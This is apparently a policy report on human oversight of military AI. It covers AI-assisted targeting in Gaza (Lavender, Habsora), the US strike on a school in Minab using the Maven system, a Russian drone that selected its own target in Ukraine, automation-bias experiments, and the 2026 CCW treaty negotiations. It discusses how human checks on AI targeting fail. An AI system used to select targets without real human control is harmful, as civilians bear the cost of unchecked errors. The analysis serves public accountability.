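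Britain's RAISOs asked for more consistent contract terms in 2025. According to Burges Salmon, suppliers do not have to appoint an equivalent officer, although many have someone in a similar role. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026) points out that it takes specialist judgement to tell whether AI works as intended, and recommends redesigning contracts and better equipping the ministry as a customer. Useful terms would oblige a supplier to keep old versions, announce changes before making them and open its records after a suspected mistake. America's memorandum of June 2026 already calls for government approval of material changes.

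An official who accepts a model without enough evidence can fairly answer for that choice, but not for a defect that the supplier concealed. If every capable supplier refuses inspection and a minister still orders the forces to use one of their models, the minister should answer for the risk.

A model provided by an ally may be even harder to investigate. In The Cove's fictional strike, an Australian commander acts on a partner country's recommendation and has to ask the legal adviser whether they are following the partner's standard or Australia's. The commander answers to Australian law either way. Australia may have no contract with the company that built the model, and its investigators cannot compel an ally to hand over the training data.

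## How human oversight has worked in recent wars

People formally approved the attacks in Gaza and Iran discussed here, so the dispute is over how much they checked before approving them. In Ukraine, at least one Russian drone appears to have picked its own target when nobody could contact it. Much of the public evidence comes from unnamed officials or from one side in the war.

### Gaza: Habsora and Lavender

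The IDF acknowledges that it uses both tools. In November 2023 it said on its website that Habsora produces recommendations for an analyst, and that the goal is for these to fully match what a person would identify. A full match would not show that the analyst had reviewed the target independently, because an analyst who copied the software's recommendation would also produce one. The IDF also reported attacking about 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war, or more than 400 a day.

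The claims about hasty approval come mainly from two articles by Yuval Abraham, a reporter for the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew site Local Call. For the first, published in November 2023, he spoke to seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence services. One of them said a person looked over Habsora's targets before each attack but did not need to spend much time on them.

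The second article, from April 2024, makes more precise claims about Lavender. Abraham's six sources, all intelligence officers who had served in the war, said Lavender rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on the likelihood of belonging to an armed group, and at one stage marked as many as 37,000 people. About two weeks into the war, staff checked several hundred of the names by hand and judged about 90% of them correct. After that, the sources said, officers could adopt Lavender's list of junior fighters without examining the intelligence behind each name. The main check was whether the person was a man, and one officer said he had "zero added value as a human" and spent 20 seconds on each target.

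At 20 seconds per name, one officer could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. Confirming only that each target was male would catch a woman whom Lavender had marked by mistake, but it would miss a male police officer or a man with the same name as a fighter. The sources listed both among the software's errors. The officer would therefore approve most of the names marked by mistake.

The 10% error rate is uncertain. If staff checked 300 names, sampling error alone means the true rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 14%. The rate also depends on who counts as a member of an armed group, and one source complained that Lavender's training data had included civil defence workers. Ten per cent of the 37,000 people on the list would be 3,700, but nobody has published how many of those listed were attacked by the IDF.

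The IDF rejected these claims in April 2024. It said that it does not use AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one, that Lavender is only a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that its approval procedure requires analysts to examine each target independently.

Some evidence makes the first part of that denial hard to accept as stated. In February 2023, a colonel from Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, gave a talk at Tel Aviv University that The Guardian later reported. He described using machine learning to find unknown members of armed groups from the characteristics of known ones, and said that people made the final decisions. The talk does not prove that Lavender was the tool he meant, or that officers approved its results in 20 seconds.

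Independent reporting only partly supports the rest. The Guardian published the six officers' accounts on the same day as +972, but Abraham had supplied them, so its report is not independent confirmation. The New York Times independently interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, and reported in December 2024 that an order issued on the first day of the war let mid-ranking officers approve strikes that endangered up to 20 civilians. The IDF acknowledged that its rules had changed but said its forces had followed the law. The Times report makes it more credible that checks were generally loosened, but it does not confirm the figures for Lavender.

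Israel does not appear to have published an official inquiry into either tool. It has investigated individual attacks, including the one that killed seven workers of the charity World Central Kitchen on 1 April 2024. The IDF found that officers had misidentified the people in the cars and broken its procedures, and it dismissed two officers. In its published findings, it did not attribute any part of the attack to AI. Officers were watching the convoy by drone and had time between strikes but still misidentified the people in it, so slower human approval would not have prevented every mistake in Gaza.

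### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, which summarises a Bloomberg investigation, reports that two American Tomahawk missiles killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Iranian state media reported 168 deaths. In March, The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) cited two US officials who said that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible and put the deaths at 175 or more.

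In September, a fact-finding mission appointed by the UN Human Rights Council concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, according to Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The mission ruled out stray missiles and collateral damage from an attack on the nearby Revolutionary Guard compound. If this is correct, the mistake was in the choice of target, which is the kind of mistake that human approval is supposed to catch.

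The mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the attack and a second American strike that day, on a sports complex and housing in Lamerd, were war crimes. Its findings are not binding. The US State Department said it gave them no credibility, and Central Command, the American headquarters for the region, denies responsibility for the Lamerd strike.

The American government's position on Minab has been less clear. It first tried to blame Iran, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, although weapons analysts identified the fragments as parts of a Tomahawk, which Iran does not have. Hindustan Times' *US strike on Minab school, anti-govt protest crackdown* reports that President Trump said in June that "nobody" had attacked a girls' school on purpose, a statement compatible with a mistaken American strike. Associated Press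 (2026) found that the administration had still not directly accepted blame more than 120 days after the attack.

### How the school stayed on the target list

The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound. Commercial satellite images show walls and separate entrances by about 2017, and a football pitch and brightly painted buildings a year later. An American analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, according to Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike*. The database continued to list the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

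More than two dozen current and former officials spoke to Bloomberg about the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry and described several failures. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays another from CNN's sources. The last column of the table assesses what an officer reviewing the target could have done about each failure.

| Reported failure | Who reports it | How a reviewer might have caught it |
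|---|---|---|
| The 2019 note never reached the targeting database | Officials, to Bloomberg | By searching the other system |
| Staff relied on satellite images about seven years old | The New York Times | By asking for a new image |
| Senior officials ignored warnings to verify old intelligence again | Three sources, to CNN | By refusing to approve until someone had done so |
| No civilian-harm specialist reviewed the site | Officials, to Bloomberg | By sending the file to one |
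| Some staff expected the software to flag outdated or conflicting intelligence | Officials, to Bloomberg | By knowing what the software checked |

In the Iran war, American forces used the Maven Smart System, software made by the American company Palantir that combines more than 150 streams of data. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Maven merged radar signals, images and intercepted communications into one picture, identified the unit best placed to strike a target, and proposed routes and munitions. Officials told Bloomberg that it cut much of the work on target lists from hours to minutes. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war.

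The Decoder cites earlier reports that Maven contained Anthropic's Claude model and suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. These reports do not establish that Claude or any other AI proposed the school as a target, and the school had been in the military's database for years. There is also no evidence that Maven malfunctioned. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in it, and that nothing shows its software was at fault.

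Unnamed sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blame people rather than AI for the strike. Software can detect changes between old and new satellite images, but it is unclear whether anyone asked for such a comparison. Reviewers who saw only outdated material would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military.

In May 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, because intelligence staff had mistaken it for a Yugoslav arms agency. The databases meant to prevent such mistakes still listed the embassy at its old address. Several people reviewed the target without catching the error, and no AI was involved.

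AI may still have made the mistake in Minab more likely, by letting a headquarters process so many targets that nobody stopped to question an individual one. But the time pressure was partly a choice. Reviewing each of 1,000 targets for ten minutes would take about 167 hours, which 14 officers could complete in one 12-hour shift. The school was a fixed site and had stood behind its own walls for nine years. A commander could have held back any fixed target with old imagery until someone had looked at a new picture.

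The accounts from Bloomberg and CNN differ on what the software did. Bloomberg's sources describe staff who trusted Maven to warn them, which it did not do. CNN's sources say the Pentagon's target-development platform did contain alerts about old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency". Both could be true if the alerts gave only the age of a record and staff assumed that Maven would catch anything more serious. The problem Bloomberg describes calls for better software and training, while the one CNN describes calls for a rule that nobody can approve a target until someone has resolved the alert.

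Palantir has since added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and check for reasons to disqualify it. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that these functions had already found some anomalies. This would help with the first problem, but officers in a hurry could ignore the new warnings too.

The Pentagon's findings would show which account is right. According to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, officials say the inquiry has been almost finished for months, but in October advisers to Hegseth planned to hold the report until after the elections at the earliest. The report does not appear to have come out since. A provision in the House's draft defence bill would require the Pentagon to send the report to the armed services committee within 30 days of completing it. The Pentagon says the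 inquiry is still under way, so it could delay the start of those 30 days.

### Ukraine: drones that finish an attack alone

Russia and Ukraine both routinely use drones with "last-mile autonomy". An operator finds and selects a target on the screen, and software steers the drone for the final seconds, even if jamming has cut the radio link. A person has approved the target, but nobody can cancel the attack once the link is gone.

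Ukraine's defence ministry said in September 2026 that successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since the start of the year, and that a human decides when to use the technology. In its tests that month, a drone had to lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it without the pilot touching the controls. Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* reports these figures but not the number of attacks on the wrong object. A count of successful strikes also excludes failures, which matter more for judging how well the operators choose.

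The clearest known case of a drone choosing its own target occurred on 6 July 2026. The public account comes mainly from a New York Times investigation published on 24 August, which most other outlets repeat. About six small Russian drones flew into the city of Zaporizhzhia without transmitting any radio signals. Their operators had sent them towards a petrol station 14 kilometres from the front. One drone then selected a target, most likely the station's propane tanks. It missed, hit the wall of an apartment building and exploded near people sheltering there. The explosion killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksiy Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpiy, 48.

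The physical evidence is better than for earlier claims of this kind. Investigators found cameras in the wreckage but no antennas for reaching an operator. Two of the drones contained an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer that sells from $249. It is not on sale in Russia but is available through resale markets, according to *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026). The computer's contents were unencrypted, so specialists could read the terrain images the drone used to navigate and the code for recognizing the objects it had been trained to attack. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) also reports that the recognition code was readable.

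This strongly suggests that nobody could have approved or stopped the attack after launch. The drone's target is less certain. The code lists the kinds of object it could attack, but the particular object is an inference from the training and the flight path. Ukrainian officers and investigators supplied much of the evidence, and Ukraine has an interest in how the world sees Russian weapons. Russia does not appear to have explained how the drone worked.

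Kateryna Bondar of CSIS told The New York Times that this was the first documented case of civilians killed by a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting. Earlier cases may have gone undocumented, since most drones leave wreckage that is harder to analyse. International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* describes another autonomous model, the MS001, which Ukrainian air defence intercepted in the Sumy region.

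It is not clear that an operator would have saved these three people. The people who launched the drones had already chosen a petrol station in a city, so they would probably have approved its propane tanks as well. The fatal error seems to have been in the steering. An operator with a live picture might have broken off the attack when the drone drifted towards an apartment building, or might have missed the tanks too. The case is better evidence for keeping a means of stopping an attack than for having a person approve the target.

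Russia's standard for human control does not clearly forbid such a weapon. Russia's 2025 paper for the UN lists eight methods of control. Two of them are limits on the place and the type of object, and the operators set both. A third is timely intervention, which was impossible because the weapon had no antenna.

### Experiments on automation bias

Wars rarely provide a fair comparison between attacks with and without a careful human check, so researchers have run experiments. They usually distinguish two kinds of automation bias: errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the software gave no warning, and errors of commission, in which a person follows the software's advice despite good evidence against it.

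*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports an early experiment that produced both kinds of error among 80 students in a simplified flight simulator. Half of the students had a computer that monitored the instruments and was usually right. When it failed to announce an event, they missed it about 40% of the time, although the instruments showed it clearly. Students without the computer missed only about 3% of the same events. If Bloomberg's sources are right, staff at Central Command made a similar error of omission when they took Maven's silence as a sign that the intelligence was sound.

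The experiment closest to a targeting decision tested errors of commission. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) put more than 500 students and online volunteers in charge of a simulated armed drone. Participants saw a quick series of pictures with symbols marking enemies and civilians. They then saw one picture again without its symbol, decided whether it had been marked enemy or civilian, and heard a robot's randomly generated opinion before making a final choice. When the robot disagreed, participants usually changed their answer, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, no better than chance.

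A rough calculation shows how this could affect an approval step. Suppose software marks 50 of 100 civilians as enemies at random, and a reviewer who judges alone mistakes civilians for enemies 30% of the time. If the reviewer ignores the software's opinion, 15 of the 50 will be wrongly approved. If the reviewer defers to the software in two-thirds of their disagreements, about 38 will be. The reviewer still saves about 12 people, but an independent reviewer would have saved 35.

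Real targeting software is surely more accurate than random guessing, and officers have more to go on than a glimpse of a picture. Some of the deference in the experiment may have been reasonable, since the volunteers were unsure of their memories and had no reason to think the robot was guessing. Officers in a headquarters often don't know their software's error rate either.

Horowitz and Kahn (2024) studied who is most likely to defer to AI. In their survey experiment, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft as friendly or hostile. Some then received advice, attributed to either a human analyst or an AI system, and could change their answers. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among people who knew the most.

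This result gives armies a reason to test whether short introductory courses take officers from distrust to overconfidence. It does not show that they do, because the researchers compared people who already differed in knowledge and did not train anyone. The participants were members of the public with nothing at stake. Horowitz and Kahn first released their results in 2023, before many people used AI daily, and the pattern may have changed since.

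For current AI, better evidence comes from medicine. Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of AI training, six written cases to diagnose with optional advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored about 73% on average, compared with 85% for the doctors who received sound advice. The sample was small, and a diagnosis on paper differs greatly from a strike. But the participants were trained professionals working in their own field, so they resemble targeting officers more closely than students with a simulated drone do.

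Some participants in each experiment rejected bad advice, so these experiments do not show that human approval is useless. But the results undermine the assumption that people will catch most errors just because they have the power to refuse. They also suggest an easy improvement, which is to have officers record their own judgement of the evidence before they see the software's recommendation. This is not a complete safeguard, since the volunteers with the drone also gave their own answers first, and it would not have saved the school in Minab if the officers had been looking at the same seven-year-old images. However, a record of every reversal would at least show a headquarters how often its officers deferred to the software.

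No published experiment seems to have tested serving officers with Maven, Habsora or similar software. Armed forces could run one in peacetime. Airports already insert false images of weapons into the X-ray pictures that security staff examine, and count how many they notice. A headquarters could similarly plant schools and clinics in the target lists it uses in exercises, and measure how many its officers reject when they have ten minutes per target and when they have 20 seconds.

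## Whether national policy is enough or a treaty is needed

Governments on both sides of this dispute accept that the law of war applies to autonomous weapons. The United States and Russia argue that this law is enough if each country implements it through national policy. Khaama Press reports that around 100 countries want new binding rules. Many supporters of a treaty distrust national policies because ministers can rewrite them. In November 2026 the two camps agreed to work on an international instrument for two more years, but left open whether it would be legally binding.

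### The case for national policy

A defence ministry can set precise national rules on which official reviews a weapon, what its trials must include and which software updates require new trials, and it can correct a bad rule within months. A treaty acceptable to more than 100 governments will be vaguer, and amending it may take years. India told other governments in September 2026 that rules must keep pace with the technology, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

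Compliance with a treaty would also be hard to check. Inspectors can count missile silos, but they cannot tell from the outside whether a drone needs a person's approval to attack, and a software update could remove that requirement after an inspection. A government that complied could lose an advantage to one that cheated.

The countries that matter most to a treaty on autonomous weapons might not join it. The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel all stayed out of the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines. If they also stayed out of this one, the treaty would mainly restrain armies that had few autonomous weapons.

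These are serious objections, but relying on national policy works only where a country has one, and other countries cannot rely on a rule they have never seen. The case for national policy is therefore fairly strong for the United States, whose directive is public, and much weaker for China, Russia and India, which have published few instructions to their own forces.

### The case for a treaty

A treaty is harder to abandon than a policy. President Trump needed only a memorandum to order a new version of the American directive. A state that wants to leave the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the treaty under which the Geneva talks take place, must give a year's notice. If it is at war when the year ends, it stays bound until the war is over. A protocol on autonomous weapons added to the CCW could therefore still bind a government when it was most tempted to drop it. Even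 so, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have left the landmine treaty since 2025 because they feared a Russian attack.

A treaty can also address each side's fear of being the only one to hold back. Two rival armies might both prefer to keep a person in charge of choosing targets, but neither will do so for long if it expects the other to stop. National policy cannot solve this problem because only a treaty includes a promise from the rival. That promise is less reassuring than one in a missile treaty because compliance is harder to inspect.

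Common rules would also reduce confusion. Austria warned in September that "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations" could undermine international law. France and the United States already use different labels for the same munition.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, wants a treaty to add to existing law. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not risk serious violations, because they might attack soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender. It also fears that police forces or criminals would acquire them.

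The ICRC's second proposal would limit autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that temporarily carries soldiers. The bus is a lawful target during the trip, but it may be carrying ordinary passengers again when the weapon arrives. A tank is very unlikely to change in this way.

Both proposals would rule out some militarily useful autonomous weapons or attacks. The first would prohibit defending a base with a gun that selects and shoots attacking soldiers by itself, which the American directive allows after senior review. The second would prohibit an autonomous weapon from attacking a lorry full of ammunition, although a person could still order an attack on the lorry. The ICRC's case is strongest where a weapon spends a long time searching for targets in places that civilians also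 use.

The best precedent for a treaty is the CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding laser weapons, which the United States, Russia and China all joined. Governments agreed to it before such lasers were common on the battlefield. But armies had little need for blinding lasers, whereas they are already buying drones that can find their own targets.

### The Political Declaration, the REAIM summits and UNIDIR's guidelines

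Governments have also tried voluntary commitments. The most detailed is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, which the United States proposed in February 2023 and revised that November. By the end of 2024, nearly 60 governments had endorsed it, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan, Australia and Canada, but China, Russia and India had not.

Endorsing governments say that their armed forces should:

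- carry out legal reviews or take similar steps to keep the use of AI lawful;
- have senior officials oversee uses with serious consequences, including weapons;
- train users to understand a system's limits and resist automation bias;
- test systems for well-defined uses throughout their service life;
- be able to detect unintended behaviour and respond, for instance by switching a system off.

The declaration covers decision-support software as well as weapons. Governments that endorse it therefore promise more about targeting programs than the Pentagon requires in Directive 3000.09. But they do not promise to have a person approve each attack, and the declaration has no inspections or penalties. The United States also removed the February version's commitment to human control over nuclear weapons decisions.

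The Netherlands and South Korea started a parallel series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), open to a wider group of countries.

| Summit | Document | Who endorsed it at the time | Who did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to action | About 60 countries, including the United States and China | Israel attended but did not sign; the hosts did not invite Russia |
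| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for action | About 60 countries, including the United States | China |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Declaration of principles | 35 of 85 countries attending, including Britain, France and Germany | The United States and China |

The 2023 call mostly asked governments to keep discussing military AI and to write national strategies. The 2024 blueprint went further and asked them to keep people appropriately involved, including through human judgement and control over the use of force. In 2026 the signatories affirmed human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and encouraged clear chains of command. They also supported sharing information about national oversight where security allows.

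The United States and China could each decline a later document without withdrawing from anything or giving notice. Officials who already want better rules can cite a voluntary commitment when they argue with colleagues, but it gives other countries little protection if the government that made it is replaced.

The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) offers more practical help in its draft guidelines of October 2024, which advise governments on developing a national strategy for AI in security and defence. The guidelines cover preparation, drafting and what should follow publication. Ministries are not obliged to follow them.

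UNIDIR has written a field manual on how the law of war applies to autonomous weapons. According to UNODA, it contains realistic scenarios on land, at sea and in the air, with questions to guide a legal analysis. A ministry without its own doctrine could use the scenarios to work out when a commander may release a loitering munition.

### The consensus rule in Geneva

The CCW dates from 1980 and has 128 parties. Its protocols restrict particular kinds of weapon, and the most recent one, on explosive remnants of war, dates from 2003. The parties decide by consensus, so a single government can block a proposal that all the others support.

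At the review conference in December 2021, most governments wanted to start negotiating binding rules on autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch mainly blamed Russia, the United States, India and Israel for preventing this. The United States suggested spending two years on a voluntary "code of conduct" instead, but the idea attracted little support.

In 2023 the parties compromised by asking a group of governmental experts to formulate "elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". This wording let governments help write possible rules without agreeing that the rules would ever bind them. The group met for 30 days over three years under a Dutch ambassador, Robert in den Bosch, and adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026.

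### What the experts agreed in September 2026

The GGE on LAWS first had to decide which weapons it was discussing. Its *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from December, describes a combination of weapons and other technology "that can identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. Hours before the report's adoption, In den Bosch explained that a system's capabilities matter, regardless of what its designers built it for. According to a United Nations transcript, the definition covers a weapon that chooses its own targets within a general class.

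This definition is close to the American one, and the circling munition would count as autonomous under both. A program that only proposes targets for an officer to approve would not count. A treaty based on this text would therefore not cover software such as Maven or Habsora.

The wording on the human role changed several times. Earlier drafts called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that In den Bosch asked whether people could exercise this control indirectly, before a system selects its target. The final text requires "control and human judgment" to ensure compliance with the law, and Italy said afterwards that people can exercise them "directly or indirectly". An officer who sets the area, time and type of target beforehand could therefore meet this requirement.

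Word order matters because "control" without "human" before it might include control by a computer. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) had urged delegates to attach "human" to both nouns. Greece also preferred the older wording, according to the United Nations, but accepted the new one because the text made clear that people exercise the control. Türkiye stated for the record that it did not read the phrase as requiring constant, direct control during every phase of a weapon's use.

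The rest of the text covers the application of humanitarian law, legal reviews, ways to reduce risk, and responsibility for a weapon's use. It is a set of agreed ideas and creates no new legal obligations. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), In den Bosch explains that he deleted one paragraph because some delegations thought "shall" sounded like a treaty, and he feared that "should" would weaken existing obligations.

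Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) welcomes the reference to human control but accuses Russia and the United States, among others, of weakening the text. Austria complained that "a few delegations" had brought fundamental changes at the last minute. France listed the subjects that were missing:

- legal reviews of modified weapons;
- limits on a weapon's ability to change its own mission parameters;
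- technical details of testing;
- how to put accountability into practice.

The second omission is the most important for human control. On 4 September Türkiye was still explaining how it interpreted a paragraph on mission parameters, so negotiators probably removed or weakened the limit in the last hours. A firm limit would have resembled the French ethics committee's test, under which a weapon must not extend its own rules of attack. The United States agreed with France that the group had more work to do on modified weapons, and said the group had run out of time on the subject.

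### The vote in New York and the mandate of November 2026

In October, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who chairs the relevant committee, then suggested a slower timetable of 15 days in 2027 and 15 in 2028. Løvold (2026) reports both proposals in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*.

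On 29 October the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, passed a resolution calling on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument", with 163 votes in favour, five against and nine abstentions. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against. The vote shows wide support for negotiations, but an "instrument" need not be a treaty, so some of the 163 may have had voluntary guidelines in mind. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, which the campaign published during the November conference, gives a better idea of support for binding rules.

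Several governments took positions between the two camps. Switzerland wanted a binding treaty but was willing to combine it with political commitments. France said a mandate to negotiate was possible and that it would accept one everyone could support. Britain and China also stressed the need for broad agreement. Japan wanted to keep developing rules that could win consensus, while India preferred more discussion and a chance for governments to compare how they were applying the agreed elements. Türkiye opposed using the group's work as the basis for a treaty.

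The CCW's review conference met in Geneva from 16 November and ended early on 21 November. Conference president Julien Thöni told reporters that some delegations refused to accept the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak. The parties agreed instead that the expert group would "elaborate" an instrument over the next two years. The group will also recommend the instrument's legal form and may propose a binding protocol.

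Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding instrument was still open, A News reports. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, and Yeni Şafak quotes Stop Killer Robots' complaint about a "watered-down mandate". The new mandate goes a step further than the last one because the group must now produce an instrument, not just elements of one. But the consensus rule still applies, so any government that objects to a treaty in 2028 can block it, as it could have in 2026.

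Supporters could negotiate outside the CCW, as governments did for landmines and cluster munitions. Nobody would then have a veto, but the United States and Russia would probably stay away. South Africa wants a negotiating mandate but opposes moving the talks because it thinks separate forums would deepen divisions. Staying in the CCW makes sense for countries that want to restrain the major military powers, as long as those powers might still accept something useful. If the two years produce only voluntary guidelines, the case for leaving will be much stronger.

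### Which national formulas fit the September text

The September text does not require any government to change its policy. If its wording became binding, most of the national formulas would fit it in substance, largely because it allows people to exercise control indirectly. The assessments in the table are based on each country's published documents.

| Country | What already fits | What would have to change |
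|---|---|---|
| United States | Human judgement, legal reviews and testing | Little, if the rewritten directive keeps these requirements |
| Britain | Human supervision or limits set beforehand | Little |
| Australia | Controls from design to use, and legal reviews | Little |
| Canada | A promise of human involvement | It would need instructions for applying the promise to weapons |
| France | Limits set by a commander | Some "partially autonomous" weapons would count as autonomous, and the committee's advice would have to become an order |
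| Germany | Rejection of weapons completely outside human control | It would need a rule for weapons under partial or indirect control |
| Japan | Screening of research projects for human judgement | The screening would have to extend to imported weapons and to their use |
| Israel | Approval of targets that analysts identify | It would need a rule for weapons that select targets themselves, unless an unpublished one exists |
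| China | "Always under human control", for acceptable weapons | It would need orders to its own forces and a rule for weapons it calls neither acceptable nor unacceptable |
| Russia | Limits on target, place and time | Its definition would have to include munitions, and a computer could not replace the person in control |
| India | A statement that human judgement is "essential" | It would have to add human control to its evaluation framework |

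The American, British and Australian rules need the fewest changes because they already accept decisions made before launch. Several other countries would mainly need to turn a diplomatic statement into instructions that an officer must follow.

Stricter treaty terms would affect the weapons themselves. Earlier drafts included the ability to deactivate or neutralise a weapon. If that were binding, a circling munition might need a radio link that survived jamming or a reliable way to abort its own attack. Under the ICRC's limit to objects that are military by nature, an army could still use the munition to find and attack rocket launchers, but no longer lorries.
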